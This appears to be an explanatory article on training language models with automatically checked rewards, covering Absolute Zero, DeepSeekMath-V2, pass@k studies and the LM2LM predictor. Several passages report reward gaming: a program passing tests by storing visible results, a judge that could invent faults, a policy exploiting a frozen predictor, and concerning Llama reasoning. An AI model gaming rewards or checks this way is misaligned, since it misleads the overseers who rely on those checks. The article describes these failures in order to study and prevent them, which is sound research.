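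| Task | How a program checks the answer | What each problem needs |
|---|---|---|
| A competition problem with a numerical answer | Compares it with an answer key | The problem and its answer |
| A program written to a description | Runs it on test cases | The description and the tests |
| An indefinite integral | Compares numerical values at sampled points | The function to integrate |
| A formal theorem | Checks every step in Lean | The statement |
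| The output of a given program | Runs the program | The program and an input |

The checkers in the first two rows usually rely on a person's knowledge, in the form of an answer key or tests. The Qwen team's reinforcement-learning problems were of this kind. The other checkers don't need a known solution, so they can reward an answer that nobody had found before. A computer can also produce the problems. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that He and colleagues cite, trained on millions of mathematical problems that software had translated into formal language. Some of those translations were probably wrong, but a valid proof of a mistranslated statement is still useful for training.

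### A model that writes its own programming tasks

*Absolute Zero* uses the last row of the table to do without human-written problems. One model both proposes and solves tasks, each built from a program, an input and an output. Take a program that multiplies its input by 24. With the input 17, its output is 408, and the model can face three kinds of task:

- Predict the output, given the program and 17.
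- Find an input that makes the program return 408. Any input that works counts.
- Write the program, given a short description and some pairs of inputs and outputs.

For the last kind, the system holds back half the pairs and uses them as tests. This makes it harder for a program to pass by storing the visible results, as the fake multiplication program did.

Python checks each proposed program by running it. It rejects programs that fail or call certain risky packages, and runs the rest twice to make sure the output stays the same. The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer gets 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails. If the solver gets a task right in two of eight attempts, the proposer gets 0.75. R-Zero also rewarded difficulty, but here the label comes from running the program rather than from a majority vote.

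The researchers started the loop with a single program that returns its input unchanged. The table shows average scores for 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Human-curated training problems | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder version, before training | – | 56.6 | 23.9 |
| Coder version, *Absolute Zero* | None | 61.6 | 39.1 |
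| General version, trained on mathematics (ORZ) | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 |
| Mathematics version, trained on mathematics (Oat-Zero) | 8,500 | 45.5 | 44.3 |

Averaged over both fields, the self-taught model did better than every model trained on human-curated problems. In mathematics alone, several of those models did better than it, so good human problems were still useful. Larger models gained more, with overall gains of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model levelled off within about 200 steps while the other two kept improving.

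"Zero data" describes only this stage of training. The models had already been trained on a great deal of human-written code, and people chose the three kinds of task.

### Proofs that no program can check

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge model to score such proofs. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of these proofs: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The judge wrote a critique and a score for each proof, and its reward was 1 minus the gap between its score and the expert's.

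A judge could still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults it described. The experts therefore also scored critiques, and the researchers used those scores to train the model to check whether a reported fault was real. Adding this check to the reward raised the average quality of critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the checking model itself.

The judge then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. That model also had to assess its own work, and the proof counted for 0.76 of the reward and the assessment for 0.24. If the judge gives a proof 0, the model still earns 0.24 for correctly explaining the flaw, but it earns nothing if it calls the proof perfect.

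As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, which would normally require new expert labels. Shao and colleagues automated this in steps:

1. The judge writes many independent critiques of a new proof.
2. The model checks each reported fault several times, and a majority decides whether it is real.
3. If enough critiques with the lowest score survive, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported fault survives, the proof gets 1. Unclear cases go to experts, or the researchers discard them.

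This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. With heavy computation at test time, the final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own judge.

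DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that developers can keep training a learned judge for at least two rounds without new human labels. But the judge was first trained on expert labels for both proofs and critiques, and the contest results don't show how much those two rounds helped.

### Who supplied the reward in Countdown?

He et al. tested rewards based on checking answers with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 17, 20 and 4 and a target of 408, one solution is 17 × (20 + 4). Finding a solution can take many attempts, but a short program can check one immediately. They trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 puzzles, comparing a "self-verification" reward, an entropy reward, and the true score from a program.

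In the self-verification runs, the reward almost certainly came from the model's own verdict, although one sentence in the description could mean that the scoring program supplied it. Elsewhere, He and colleagues call the self-verification reward a proxy and list training on the true score as a separate run. They also report that the reward's agreement with the program fell around step 200, then recovered and stayed above 50%. A reward taken from the program would always have agreed with it.

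The experiment is therefore evidence about self-judging on an easily checked task, not about external checkers. The results are fairly encouraging, since true accuracy kept rising and both models did better than with the entropy reward. But the 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two differently worded judging prompts, a sensitivity to wording that a scoring program would not have. A version already trained to follow instructions learned with both prompts, and its accuracy rose from above 60% to above 80%.

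### New ability or likelier answers?

A perfect checker can reward only answers that the model produces. This raises the question of whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more likely to give correct answers that it could already find. Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

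1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving one problem in a single attempt from 10% to 90%, and lowers its chance on another from 2% to 0%. Its average accuracy across the two rises from 6% to 45%, but its pass@256, the expected share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts, falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with a single attempt, but their base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Lucky guesses didn't explain the base models' success. Among the hardest GSM8K problems it could solve, a base model answered 25 correctly, and 24 of those had at least one attempt with valid reasoning.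 Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets the limit for current RLVR, whereas distillation from a stronger teacher can go beyond it.

NVIDIA's ProRL project suggested that earlier runs had been too short. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), it trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps, using 16,000 GPU hours, and found solution strategies beyond the base model's. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this approach levelled off at about 3,000 steps, after which mathematics scores fell. A lack of human labels can't explain that plateau, because automatic checks supplied the rewards.

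The number of attempts per problem mattered more. ProRL used 16. Scores rose again when Liu and colleagues raised the number to 512. If a method works in 1% of attempts, 16 attempts have a 15% chance of including at least one success, while 512 have a 99% chance.

The largest comparison from 2026 mostly supports Yue and colleagues. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from and divided each change in accuracy into three parts. "Finishing" is answering before the token limit, "reliability" is being right more often after finishing, and "reach" is solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus problems that only the starting model solved. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. For a later version of ProRL's model, the whole gain on physics problems at the token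 limit used in training came from finishing. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of these successes held up when the models tried again or someone read the solutions.

Eight attempts are far fewer than 256, but more attempts would probably shrink reach further, because the starting models would solve more problems. A bigger limitation is that reach is a net figure, so lost abilities can offset new ones.

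In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with ordinary RLVR. The model became able to solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts before training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. From the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data, its average accuracy on two difficult test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

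The researchers attribute the loss of variety to training on problems the model can already solve. One success in eight attempts suggests that the model would almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts (a pass@256 of nearly 100%). Further training on that problem can't extend what the model can do, but it still reduces variety. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Such training has no correct answer to reward, so it can only make the sampled wrong answers less likely.

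Their full method, which gives most weight to these problems, raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On the other three test sets, the gain was at most 0.4 points. The model may already have been able to solve some of these "new" problems, since a model that succeeds once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports a less hopeful result on a path-finding task. Four methods learned nothing when the base model never succeeded, but every method worked on an easier version that the model solved about 20% of the time.

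Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making a model's existing skills more reliable can let it find solutions it previously couldn't. If a solution has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it succeeds about once in 56 million attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. No step is new, but the model can now solve a problem that it practically never could. It can then receive rewards for that problem and move on to longer ones.

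Studies of models' internal activity haven't settled the matter. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training but clearly present at the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed the model's output probabilities but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. The two papers measured different things, so both may be right.

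### Proofs that people did not have

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In October, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof, along with a Lean version, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

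Nobody knew these proofs beforehand, so no human label could have contained them. They rule out the strongest form of the common claim, that a model can never get past what its human judges already know. They also make it hard to argue that such an answer was "already there" in a base model. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, but for a proof of this length the chance is too small to matter in practice.

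The proof of the Riemann hypothesis still involved human guidance. Levent Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Like other language models, Claude had also learned from mathematics that people wrote.

Lean confirmed the finished proofs, but this doesn't show that Lean or any other checker supplied rewards during training. DeepSeekMath-V2 is more direct evidence about which kinds of training work, because its developers published their method.

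### When checking is possible but expensive

Some answers can be checked only by running a costly experiment. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose changes to how other language models are built and trained. To check a proposal, they train a small model with the change and measure how well it predicts new text. One check can take about 45 hours on a high-end GPU. Checking all 25,600 proposals in a typical reinforcement-learning run would take more than a million GPU hours and cost over $16 million.

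The LM2LM method therefore uses a predictor. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model writes new proposals, and GPT-6 Sol estimates how much each one would help, based on the results of 100 real experiments. These estimates provide the Qwen model's reward.

With a fixed set of results, the predictor failed in the same way as a frozen reward model. At step 16, it ranked 72% of pairs of proposals correctly. By step 128, after training had changed the proposals, it ranked only 37% correctly, worse than guessing. For one model, it predicted a clear benefit from an optimiser change that did harm in real experiments. The share of training proposals for that model that used the change rose from 30% to 79%.

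To correct the predictor, LM2LM periodically runs the current proposals that the predictor rates highest and adds the measured results to its prompt. With these corrections, ranking accuracy was still 61% at step 128. The share of proposals with the harmful optimiser change fell to 8% after the first correction.

The researchers also compared three ways to use the same 200 experiments. The table shows the average improvement on new tasks from the resulting proposals, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text.

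| Experiments available to the predictor | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| 200 chosen before training | 14.76 |
| 100 before training, 100 on randomly chosen current proposals | 10.84 |
| 100 before training, 100 on the highest-rated current proposals | 17.06 |

Fresh results helped only when they came from testing the proposals that training was about to reinforce. Fresh results on randomly chosen proposals did worse than old results. The differences may partly reflect chance, but the comparison holds the number of labels fixed, which few studies of human feedback do. With 300 experiments in its prompt, GPT-6 Sol wrote proposals of its own that brought an average improvement of 6.15.

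LM2LM supports the narrow version of the common claim, because a frozen, learned reward became misleading as the policy changed. New measurements of the policy's latest outputs corrected this without new human votes. But the goal was limited to lowering a small model's prediction loss, and Lin and colleagues did not test whether the changes produce better answers for users.

### Beyond what a program can check

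Gains from training with automatic checkers carry over to other subjects with definite answers. All 20 models in Yang's comparison had trained on competition mathematics, and most had seen little or no physics in that training. Sixteen of them had started from models that nearly always finished their answers within the token limit, and all 16 became more reliable on physics problems, by an average of 3.2 percentage points.

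*Absolute Zero* reports that its self-taught model gained 15.2 points in mathematics from training on programming tasks, while models trained on human-written programming problems gained an average of only 0.65. The comparison is a little unfair, because most of those models started from a version that was already better at mathematics. The two that started from the same coder model as the self-taught one gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, which is still far less.

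Some of the improvement on tests may have little to do with reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that base models scored higher when any marked answer in a response counted, not just one in the expected place. RLVR trains a model to put its answer where the checker can find it, which is of little use when someone asks for advice or a story.

Even within mathematics, training on checkable answers doesn't reliably improve the parts of a solution that a simple checker ignores. Shao and colleagues observe that models trained to reach correct final answers still often write invalid proofs and frequently accept flawed proofs as correct. Improving the proofs required a judge trained on expert labels.

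Automatic checkers fall further short on tasks with several good outcomes. Yang, Fu and colleagues list creative writing, open-ended questions and complex interactions with software among the tasks that lack an exact check. Training for these still relies on human preferences, written criteria or another model's judgement. A checker can also miss undesirable behaviour on the tasks it does cover. In *Absolute Zero*, the reward depended only on the task's result and format, and a Llama model sometimes wrote reasoning during training that concerned the researchers enough to call for work on safety.
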